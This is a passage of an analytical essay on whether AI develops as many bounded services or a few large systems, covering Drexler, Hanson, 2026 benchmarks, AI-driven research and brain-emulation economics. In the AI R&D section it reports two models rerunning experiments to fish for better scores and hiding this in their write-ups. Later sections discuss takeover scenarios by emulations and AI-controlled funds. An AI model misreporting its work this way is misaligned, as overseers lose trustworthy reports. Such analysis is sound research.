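- One system: 160 − s + g

Splitting the work is cheaper when 160 + t < 160 − s + g, which simplifies to t + s < g. With t = 5, s = 10 and g = 20, two systems cost 165 and one costs 170, so the hospital should keep them separate. If s rises to 30, a single system costs 150 and the hospital should combine them. The two options cost the same when s = 15.

Coase's point about the size of firms also applies to AI systems. Suppose that each further task the hospital adds to the joint system saves 30, plus 5 in connections, but that the burden of added complexity is 20 for the second task, 30 for the third and 40 for the fourth. The second task then brings a net gain of 15 and the third a gain of 5, but the fourth brings a loss of 5, so the hospital should stop at three. Much of the debate contrasts thousands of narrow services with one system that does everything, but the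 efficient size could easily lie in between.

The hospital also counts only the costs it pays. If a larger system is more likely to harm people elsewhere, g includes that risk only if a law or an insurer makes the hospital pay for it. Drexler's hope that the safer design will also be cheaper depends on ordinary engineering costs making g large.

### The case for large units

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, posted a summary of Drexler's report in January 2019 and added an objection based on experience with deep learning. For example, engineers used to build image recognition systems by designing a separate part for each step. Training one network *end to end*, from the raw image to the final answer, worked better. The same had happened with language, and Shah thought it was happening with robotics. He expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power,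 but he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

Drexler replied by email, and Shah posted parts of the exchange. Drexler attributed the widespread belief in the efficiency of unified agents to "an illusion of simplicity", in line with his point about drawing boundaries around systems. Shah was not persuaded, but he separated two questions that the argument had treated as one: whether AI would be modular or integrated, and whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals. He and Drexler disagreed about the first but may have disagreed much less about the second. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that systems trained on bounded tasks would stay specialized and not search broadly for long-term plans, though he still worried that training might produce a system with goals of its own. A large integrated system would be harder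 to inspect but would not necessarily be the kind of agent that Bostrom feared.

One commenter doubted that the choice had to be so sharp and imagined a language model shared by a translator, a keyboard's autocorrect and several text classifiers. These would look like separate services, but each would send information about its errors back to the shared model, improving it for all of them. Shah broadly agreed that there was a spectrum, and added that the shared part would become harder for people to interpret as it adapted to all its users. Another commenter suggested measuring the benefit of sharing by connecting the inner layers of two networks that are learning different tasks, such as playing Mario and translating Greek. The strength of the connections that develop would give a rough estimate of s by showing how useful what one network learns is to the other.

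Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that many complex tasks could be split at all. His example was the post he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised it constantly as he wrote, drawing on conversations, essays and general knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. In the illustration's terms, t would be enormous, because nearly everything would have to pass through the connection.

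Ngo also argued that s is large. Humans use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so services that need similar faculties would probably work better as one system. A system that could also learn new tasks quickly, without retraining, would be better still, but it would hardly be a service any more. Even if most of the parts stayed small, something would have to choose and combine them for each new job. Ngo thought this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods, in which case the overseer itself might be a large lump.

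He accepted the model's prediction that services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything, but he doubted its account of what would come next.

In a comment on Shah's post, Wei Dai asked why joining services should be difficult. Couldn't someone connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet? Shah answered that this would differ from training a single agent to pursue one goal, because people could still inspect the plans before they were carried out. That difference is real, but it protects only users who want to inspect the plans.

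The third January critic, McCluskey (2019), was more hesitant. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, he observed that modularity normally makes software easier to build but seems to matter less in machine learning, where a typical system relearns from scratch much that it could have got from another component. If he is right, keeping everything in one system carries less of a penalty, and g is smaller than a software engineer would expect. But he also noted that products combine machine learning with much ordinary software, for which modules remain valuable. And he suspected that research papers give a misleading picture, because a paper about one new feature rarely needs to cover how a whole product fits together.

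He also distrusted his own intuition that a unified AI would be more visionary and more eager to improve than a collection of services. The intuition came from comparing driven businessmen such as Bill Gates with bureaucracies such as the post office, and he could find no rigorous reason to believe it. He suggested that people may underrate collections of services, as they do markets, because decentralized systems are hard to picture.

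### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought the critics dismissed the history of software and business too quickly. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he wrote that beginners in programming tend to overestimate how easy it is to build a large system without much structure, just as many people once overestimated how easy it would be to build enormous firms. Machine learning systems have less visible structure than the programs they replaced. But even the best of them in 2019 had a lot of structure, and Hanson expected systems of much larger scope to need a lot more. Throughout history, some kinds of systems have become more integrated and others less, and he saw no general trend toward a single integrated system.

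This amounts to a claim that g keeps rising as a system takes on more work, which is plausible. It answers anyone who imagines a future AI as a uniform mass. But Ngo had said explicitly that he was not arguing against modular AI. He expected modules that no person had specified and perhaps no person could understand, because training finds better ways to divide up the work than engineers do. A human brain has lobes, but nobody regards each lobe as a bounded service or thinks that having lobes makes a person harmless. For Drexler's purposes, the parts need known jobs, and people need to be able to read what passes between them. Hanson may be right that large systems will be full of structure, but it need not be the kind Drexler requires.

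McCluskey proposed a test that would at least show how far machine learning was pushing developers away from separate parts. The driving software of a self-driving car should contain more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was generally right about modularity, and fewer if he was wrong. McCluskey searched briefly in 2019, found no clear answer, and asked his readers.

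## Whether AI has come in large or small units since 2019

A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text. McCluskey had proposed counting the separately trained modules in a product, but a product's parts may now all run on one model, so the count is no longer very useful. Companies train AI in much larger units than Drexler described, though they often use it in small ones. None of them has stayed far ahead of its rivals in public tests.

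### One model for many tasks

A *foundation model* is one large model that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The company can adapt it by *fine-tuning*, a short further round of training on examples of one task, or by giving it written instructions.

One critic, reviewing Drexler's report more than four years later, thought this was the main thing missing from it. The report gave the critic the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as possible, and that automation would spread slowly from the tasks that are cheapest to automate to the most expensive. Training a new model for each task might have made sense with the small training budgets of 2018, but it is very wasteful if each model needs 10^25 arithmetic operations of training to perform adequately.

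The critic illustrated this with invented figures. If automating each task cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable tasks and leave the rest until the economy had grown enough to pay for them. If instead a general model cost $999 billion and each adaptation cost $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but a hundred tasks would cost about $1.1 trillion rather than $100 trillion. Society would then go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. The critic called this one big innovation "lump", the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

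The example is strong evidence about tasks. In terms of the hospital arithmetic, the saving from shared knowledge, s, turned out to be huge during training. The example doesn't refute Hanson's claim about innovation, which concerned how much progress a single party holds. If three companies each built a general model in the same year, AI could take over most tasks at once without any company having much of a lead.

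The general model could also arrive gradually. The critic granted that GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. Going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly all of them might take 5 to 10 orders of magnitude more training computation. If it took only five, the critic expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, though not one much like Yudkowsky's.

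Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, and that language models showed how one general technology could provide many services. He also conceded that this seriously weakened his argument that a unified agent would be more complicated to build, but pointed out that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role. His definition of a service still applies, since he never limited the knowledge a service could have. His expectation that the underlying systems would also be specialized has held up less well.

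### Routers, subagents and specialists

The same critic expected specialization to return once models were in use, because large general models cost more to run. A company would adapt a model to a task, then compress it as much as it could while keeping its performance acceptable. An AI translator might need little computing power, while an AI chief executive might need to be as general as possible.

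In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the economic case for specialists more fully. They propose that general capability may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them general on its own. They argue that the best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates a use for *routers*, programs that send each request to a suitable model, and for *orchestrators*, which divide a job among *subagents* and combine the results.

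Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. An orchestrator has one agent find news and company filings and another extract revenue and income from the filings. A third writes and runs code to analyze the trends, and the orchestrator summarizes the results. Tomašev and colleagues also point to new standards for connecting agents with tools and with one another, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. These standards lower t, the cost of connecting separate systems.

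Prices in late 2026 support part of this argument. Anthropic's top model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends the model for difficult, complex or long tasks, but judges that for most purposes it is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that its price is already too high to justify for many tasks.

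But a customer who picks Opus over Fable has chosen a cheaper general model, not a specialist. The spread of routers therefore doesn't show that AI is dividing into the many narrow specialists that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Their argument also relied on gaps in what any single model could do. When they wrote, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that would take a person three hours, a limit the best models have since far exceeded.

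Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round with 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research. The leading models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst at designing an informative experiment or interpreting the results. Adding more agents would help with these weaknesses only if one of them had the judgment that the others lacked.

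### One agent or several on the same budget

Several agents often do better than one, but they also tend to use more computing power, so a fair test has to give both arrangements the same amount.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams on questions that require linking several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. With equal numbers of tokens to think with, single agents did at least as well as the teams. They explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose X is the original material, Y is one agent's summary of it, and Z is what a second agent concludes from the summary alone. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I(X;Y) measures how much Y reveals about X. The second agent can't recover anything about the material that the summary left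 out.

This states more precisely Ngo's worry about dividing up the writing of his post. But the argument assumes that a single agent makes full use of everything it has read. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its material poorly or when the budget is larger. They also found that flawed benchmarks and unreliable limits on thinking, particularly with Google's Gemini 2.5, could make teams look better than they were.

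By contrast, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) finds that teams of agents get more out of a given compute budget than single agents do when each method runs at its most efficient settings. The best method was a "mixture of agents", in which several models draft answers and others combine them. The paper also criticizes the usual practice of counting arithmetic operations but not the time spent moving data in and out of memory. A single agent could therefore be more efficient than a team by one measure and less efficient by another.

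Whether splitting up the work helps can even depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on writing programs together with proofs that they are correct, compares one agent working step by step with a system that splits the job into subgoals. Splitting worked much better for Gemini 3 but worse for GPT-5 and two versions of Claude 4.5. The step-by-step agents were especially efficient on small budgets, but the divided work was easier for people to follow because they could see progress on each subgoal. Drexler wanted this kind of visibility, and a developer gets it at almost no extra cost where the two arrangements cost about the same.

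A single agent can also replace a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes giving one agent a library of skills in place of a team of specialists. The agent came close to the team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay, but once the library grew past a certain size, it became worse at picking the right skill. The main cause was similarity between skills, more than the size of the library. Sorting the skills into groups and having the agent choose a group first reduced the problem. This decline with size resembles Coase's limit on the size of firms.

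*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models the choice between spending a fixed budget on one stronger agent and spending it on many weaker ones. The better choice depends largely on an exponent β that describes how quickly one agent improves with more computing power. As a simple illustration, if an agent's errors shrink in proportion to x^(−β), where x is its computing power, then ten times the power removes about two thirds of the errors when β = 0.5 but only about a fifth when β = 0.1. There is therefore more reason to spend the money on additional agents when β is low.

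Whether those agents help also depends on how their mistakes combine. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites a result in which five agents scored 89% on a set of programming exercises because voting corrected individual errors. It notes that such advantages often reverse when agents interact with their surroundings over many steps. In a long task, one agent can build on another's mistake.

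These measurements fit Hanson's view that the best size varies from case to case, and don't support a general claim that splitting work is either more or less efficient. Customers may not follow Drexler's safety advice, since on some tasks the arrangement that is easier to supervise will cost more.

### Whether copies count as separate services

Suppose the hospital's scheduling, purchasing and billing systems are all copies of one model with different instructions. By Drexler's definition, they are still three services if each has its own task, budget and deadline. Anthropic already sells one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

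For day-to-day control, it makes sense to count copies of a general model separately. A billing copy with no access to the purchasing system can't order drugs, however capable it is in pharmacology. But its limits come from its instructions and permissions, so someone who changes the permissions can turn it into a different service in minutes. An older billing program could not have ordered drugs even with access, because it lacked the necessary capabilities.

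For innovation, the copies are better counted as one, because a single improved model can upgrade all three. Copies are also a poor substitute for the rival systems that Drexler wanted to check one another's plans, since they may share the same faults. Tomašev and colleagues mention as an advantage that agents built on one base model may be less likely to work at cross-purposes. A hospital might welcome that in systems that have to coordinate, but not in the one that audits the others.

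### How far ahead the leader gets

Hanson's other claim, that no project gets far ahead, is easier to check than it was in 2019. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for comparing models even after individual benchmarks have become too easy.

Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026, two days after the model's release. The previous high was 169, which Mantell and Stewart had reported in October for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point lead equalled a little over four months of progress. By 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's lead among public models lasted about a week.

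The index isn't precise enough for a difference of a point or two to mean much. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, while Mantell and Stewart's October list gives them 169 and 166. The overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Kan and colleagues likewise rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test but call it bad at software engineering.

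Models near the top of the list soon fall behind many others. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, that model ranked second of 151 when OpenAI released it in December 2025, and later 44th of 242. The models above it include several versions from one company, so its rank doesn't measure how many competitors passed it.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that AI progress that year had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps, although he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, partly because companies were training on a much larger scale. The length of software task that models could complete with 50% reliability was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

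All this is good evidence for Hanson's view, but Epoch can rank only the models it can test. A company that kept its best system for its own researchers could be further ahead than the index shows.

### Prices, open models and the cost of entry

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today will cost about $425 in four months, so a company with a four-month lead can charge a high price for its new abilities only briefly. A lead in weapons or in AI research could still matter, because the advantage there may come from having the ability first.

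Falling prices also make specialized models less necessary. If a general model does a job for a tenth of a cent, few customers will go to much trouble to find a narrower one at half the price. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialized models to remain slightly cheaper even as prices fall, but for many buyers the saving may not cover the cost of choosing and connecting them.

The gap between closed models and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, is another measure of how quickly abilities spread. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report a score of 160 for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 171 for the best closed models. That puts GLM-5.3 roughly six to seven months behind. The gap looks smaller on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro,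 whose Chinese developer Moonshot had promised to release the weights, scored 55 on that index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of three leading closed models that scored 53.

Many companies thus know how to build a good model, but fewer can afford to build the best one. The critic who raised the foundation-model objection argued that the fixed cost of training leaves room for only a few suppliers, and that a company with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no share of the market. This cost concentrates both computing power and revenue. The five top models whose scores Mantell and Stewart list in October all came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

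So the leading developers have stayed close together, as Hanson predicted, but their models are large. The top three could be far ahead of everyone else even if the gaps between them are small, and their customers all depend on a handful of models.

### AI systems that do AI research

One company could still pull ahead in a close race if its AI began to improve itself much faster than its rivals' AI did. In 2026, researchers tested this possibility by asking AI to invent something and by measuring how fast a whole company was progressing.

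*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a better way of training a language model. Each got 3,000 hours on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their inventions with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

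Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and they hid or played down the repetition in their write-ups. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human method. They still did not match it, which suggests that carrying out a research idea was difficult for them even when they didn't have to come up with it.

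This is evidence against the idea that either model could have pulled far ahead of its competitors on its own in the autumn of 2026. The test was demanding, though, because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded, and many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match it. The result may also soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

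The evidence from inside a company looks quite different. Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, were at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. When models from all developers were included, the estimate of 1.9 fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks.

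In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project infer from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of occurring by November. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, sometime in 2027 a company would rather have its research done by AIs alone than by the best human team without AI.

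The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because AI can speed up a laboratory's work by writing code and running experiments even if people still supply most of the important ideas. In 2019, Drexler expected much the same division of labor. His description of AI taking over research task by task has proved more accurate than his description of AI as specialized models.

How much a speed-up adds to a laboratory's lead depends on whether its competitors speed up too. Suppose two laboratories are level, and one starts to improve at twice the old rate while the other continues as before. After six months, the first is ahead by six months of progress at the old rate. That lead would be larger than Fable 5.2's, but it would take months to build up, and there would be no lead if both had doubled their speed. OpenAI's quick return to a tie suggests that Anthropic was not the only company moving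 faster.

The best remaining case for a sudden lead is that the speed-up in AI research compounds, which doesn't require any single discovery to be large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. If research ran at ten times the old rate, a laboratory one month ahead of its rivals would lead by what used to be ten months of progress. Rivals could then copy every advance as quickly as they do now and still fall further behind in what their systems can do.

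Rivals might also find it harder to copy. Hanson expected leaks to keep competitors close together, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying these confidential details might help its competitors speed up.

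## Economies of brain emulations and economies of AI services

Anthropic can run as many copies of the AI systems that now speed up its research as its computers will hold. Hanson worked out the economics of copyable workers long before, for brain emulations. An *emulation*, or *em*, is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and works as the person would. Hanson wrote about ems as early as 1994, again in "Emulations Go Foom", one of his 2008 posts against Yudkowsky, and at book length in *The Age of Em* in 2016.

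### From one scan to most of the workforce

In *Episode 60* of the podcast Voices in AI, Hanson explains that making an em would take three things: cheap and fast parallel computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks. If every modeled cell responds as the real one would, the whole should behave like the person. Early scans would probably destroy the volunteers' brains.

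The 2008 post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, describes how this might become a business. Once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail, but one eventually produces an em that is sane and cooperative but very expensive to run, and its engineers look for shortcuts. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude quite easily, after which further savings would be much harder to find. The project starts renting out ems when they cost less than the professionals they replace. Hanson did not see how the project could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, and thought a leading country might at most dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

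Employers would want copies of the best workers. Hanson says in the interview that early projects would scan lawyers and software engineers at the peak of their careers, and later projects would scan younger people who could learn the new economy's jobs. Copies of one good lawyer could fill every legal job in the world, much as one musician can supply everyone's recordings. He therefore expects most ems to be copies of the few hundred most productive humans, typically running at about a thousand times human speed.

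### What happens to the wage

Suppose an accountant earns $60 an hour, and running an em of her costs $1 for each hour the em experiences. (These figures are invented.) Copying the em is free. The first firm to rent her out can charge $59 and still win every customer. A second firm with an equally good em charges $40, a third charges $20, and the undercutting stops only near $1. This price doesn't depend on what accountants earned before or how many years the original accountant trained, because nobody has to train the copies.

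At a thousand times human speed, the em does 8,000 hours of accounting in an eight-hour day, or about four years of full-time work, for $8,000. A human accountant would charge $480,000 for the same work. Employers will therefore pay her no more than about $1 an hour for it, which isn't enough to live on.

Greater demand for accounting would not help brain emulations (ems) for long. When human accountants are scarce, their wages can stay high for years while students qualify, but copying an em takes minutes. If computers run short, their owners can raise the rent from, say, $1 an hour to $20. An em would then earn $20 an hour and spend all of it on the computer it runs on. The computer's owner would get the extra $19 until manufacturers built enough computers to bring the rent back down.

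The argument depends on competition between suppliers. A company with exclusive rights to the best accountant could charge almost as much as the second-best option costs, and ems might also agree not to undercut one another. In his review of the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor, McCluskey asks whether Hanson means wages 1% or 50% above subsistence, and finds hints of the latter. Hanson tried to reassure readers by pointing out that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still did. The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes the passage on Econlib (2016), thought such attempts only made the future sound worse.

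### Growth and capital income

Hanson estimates that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and he thinks an em economy might double every month. Twelve doublings in a year would make it 4,096 times as large.

Textbook growth theory gives a reason why copyable workers would speed up economic growth so much. In a simplified model, output is Y = K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is labor, and α is about 0.3. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), while doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Today an economy can build machines quickly but needs about twenty years to raise a worker. Once factories can produce the computers that ems run on, the economy can expand capital and labor together.

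Humans in this world retire. They own all the capital at first, and Hanson expects their investments to grow about as fast as the economy, so $1,000 could become $4 million in a year. People who start with no investments don't benefit from this growth. In a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he acknowledges that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages and might starve without charity or insurance.

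Hanson proposes to split shares in a worldwide index fund into two tickets. One becomes a full share if automation suddenly takes most jobs, for example if labor force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. The other becomes a full share if this doesn't happen by a set date. Workers would buy the first kind, and investors who doubt that it will happen would buy the second. If the risk is 1% a year, he estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage costs about $300 a year. That premium buys roughly one year's pay, so the payout would support a worker for life only if they had bought tickets for many years or if the shares then grew as explosively as in Hanson's scenario.

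A services economy could grow much more slowly. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks that machines still can't do. If a hospital treatment takes ten hours of work and AI does nine of them instantly, the last hour still limits the hospital to ten times as many treatments. Jones thinks these limits could delay the gains from AI for decades. If AI eventually removed nearly all of them, growth in US income per person might rise from its long-run 2% a year to more than 5%. At 5%, income would still take about 14 years to double.

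Ems largely escape the problem because each is a whole person who could do any desk job the original could do. Services take over one task after another, so the last few tasks matter a great deal. Not every economist expects those tasks to slow growth for long. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports Anton Korinek's warning that full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Korinek and Jones both now work at Anthropic.

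### The two economies side by side

| | Emulation economy | Services economy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the worker? | A whole person in software, copied from one human | An AI system doing a bounded job |
| Where do its motives come from? | The original person's nature and life, then selection of the copies that work best | Training, instructions and the way its operator sets it up |
| Does it own property? | Possibly; the law could treat it as a citizen, a debtor or a slave | No, unless someone gives it control of an account or a company |
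| Who receives the surplus? | Owners of computers and of the rights to popular ems, including retired humans | Customers, through low prices, and owners of models and computers |
| What limits concentration? | Leaks, rival projects and quarrels between ems | Rival developers, open-weight models and competition law |
| Who can be wronged? | Ems as well as humans | Humans, and also the AI systems if they have experiences |

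Hanson did not think his forecast depended much on the legal status of ems. In an earlier essay, quoted in the 2008 post, he wrote that cheap robots might be illegal workers, legal slaves, free minds who face "eviction" if they can't pay for their bodies, or free minds whose creditors can repossess them. He expected a ban on poor ems to create a huge black market, because the profits would be so large. When a commenter asked about slavery, he said he preferred free ems who rent or borrow their bodies. Wages would be about the same under each legal status, but the ems' lives would differ.

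For services, most of these questions don't arise at first. An AI translation service has no rent to pay and nothing to save for. It is less certain whether anyone could wrong it. The hosts of the Conspicuous Cognition Podcast discuss a "House Elf Problem" about whether it would be fine or monstrous to design an AI that genuinely loves being a servant. One host leans toward thinking it would be fine, and the other is much less comfortable. The question is more acute for an em, because it remembers a life in which it had other choices.

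### How software could come to own wealth

An AI service could start to accumulate wealth without stealing if someone gave it an account, let it keep what it earned and set it an open-ended goal. An open-ended trading system already has the account and the goal, and its owner could let it keep its earnings by promising to leave the profits in the fund.

Courts do not recognize software as an owner, but software can run a company that owns property. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law might already allow a company with no human members, whose founding agreement binds it to follow a program's output.

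Shulman pointed out that an em with savings can't earn a higher return than any other investor, so its share of the world's wealth depends on how much it saves. The same is true of funds controlled by AI. Suppose these funds own 1% of all wealth and people own the other 99%. Everyone earns 10% a year, but people spend half of their return and the funds spend nothing. After about a century, the funds would own as much as all the people. If returns were 100% a month and people still spent half, this would take 16 months, though people that rich would probably save more. Taxing funds that have no human beneficiaries, or requiring them to pay out their profits, could prevent this.

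### Shulman's case for a takeover by emulation

Shulman replied to Hanson in 2008 with several long comments and two guest posts. He argued that ems might bring about just the sort of sudden takeover that Hanson thought unlikely. The main reason was that a project could use its first affordable ems to do research on better ems. He defined s as the number of researcher-years that had gone into the design, h as the project's computing hardware, and e as the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The stock of research then grows according to

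ds/dt = h · e(s)

since more research makes ems cheaper, and cheaper ems do more research. Shulman thought that a government could suddenly raise h by handing over a large part of the country's server farms. Thousands of human engineers would give way to millions of copies of the best ones.

Whether this causes an explosion depends on the shape of e(s). If efficiency rises in proportion to research, so that e = cs, research doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware shortens a doubling time of one year to about five weeks. If efficiency rises only with the square root of research, it eventually grows linearly, and more hardware makes it grow faster but still linearly. Hanson expected the easy improvements to run out quickly, which would put ems closer to the second case. Neither had data on improving ems, because no ems existed.

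Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what an em researcher would cost the leading firm. Yudkowsky said the firm got its ems "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson replied that a firm that could rent an em to others for $50 an hour gives up $50 for every hour it uses the em itself. This is right if the firm has a fixed number of computers. If it can buy more, an additional copy costs it only the $1 an hour of running time, while rivals without their own ems must pay the market price. So the leader has an advantage, but only until somebody else makes an affordable em.

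Hanson's estimate that this would take no more than about a year is less reassuring than it sounds, because a year is a much larger lead in an economy that doubles every month than in one that doubles every 15 years. At a thousand times human speed, the leader's ems would gain a thousand years of experience in that year.

Shulman expected governments to seize any such project rather than let a private firm upset the balance of power. A state could scan carefully chosen loyalists, test the copies exhaustively, and restore them from saved versions whenever their values began to drift. The copies could then run the state's weapons and monitor its population. Hanson doubted that early ems would be so loyal and asked, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" He also denied that ems were more of a winner-take-all technology than other cost-cutting inventions. He thought that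 people who plan for total war often get one, and that wars had become rare.

### Whether the ems would accept eviction

Shulman's other guest post starts from Hanson's forecast and asks whether human investors could keep their wealth. He imagines that one of Google's server farms runs millions of programmers copied from a woman named Alice. A new programming language becomes popular, and ems called Bobs already know it. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so Google is about to delete the whole tightly knit group. Most other ems can expect the same before long.

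Brain emulations (ems) might use politics or violence to take capital from the people who own it. When Yudkowsky doubted that ems would passively let humans trade them, Hanson asked whether he really couldn't imagine great inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich. Shulman answered that most genocides of the previous century had involved the murder and robbery of an unusually prosperous minority. He added that even a peaceful decision to divide wealth equally could leave humans below subsistence, since ems would vastly outnumber them.

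Shulman argued that ems obedient enough to submit to deletion would also be obedient enough for their controllers to use them to take over the world. This is his strongest argument because it doesn't rely on any particular speed of improvement. But it omits intermediate cases, such as a mostly law-abiding em population that might accept retirement at a very slow speed, which costs little, or insist on a modest tax. Even so, Hanson's scenario needs institutions that protect human investors and ems from each other, and these would have to survive changes that happen faster than any human parliament can meet.

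If Caplan is right, ems would probably be more obedient than Hanson expects. On Econlib, Caplan asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who are happy to serve. Those ems would be less likely to revolt and easier for a dictator to use. They would also be much more like AI services than the varied and quarrelsome people in Hanson's book are.

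Human owners of AI services face a similar problem, though the threat is more likely to come from other humans. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) warns that higher productivity may come with a concentration of global power that undermines political institutions. A retired worker's index funds, for example, would be of little use to her if the government that enforces her claim to them no longer needed her taxes, labor or vote.

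### Bostrom's rich and empty economy

In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar outcomes, Bostrom compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million in the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had replaced most of them. Unlike horses, humans can own capital, and they could become very rich if they keep it. Bostrom worries that population growth would eventually bring average incomes back down to subsistence, and that this could happen quickly among digital minds.

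Bostrom also worried that ems might gradually replace themselves with specialized programs. An em that is bad at arithmetic could outsource it to a program, then do the same with planning or dealing with customers, and competition would favor ems that replaced most of themselves in this way. The process might end with efficient combinations of modules that have no experiences. Bostrom called this outcome "a Disneyland without children", because the economy would go on producing technical marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

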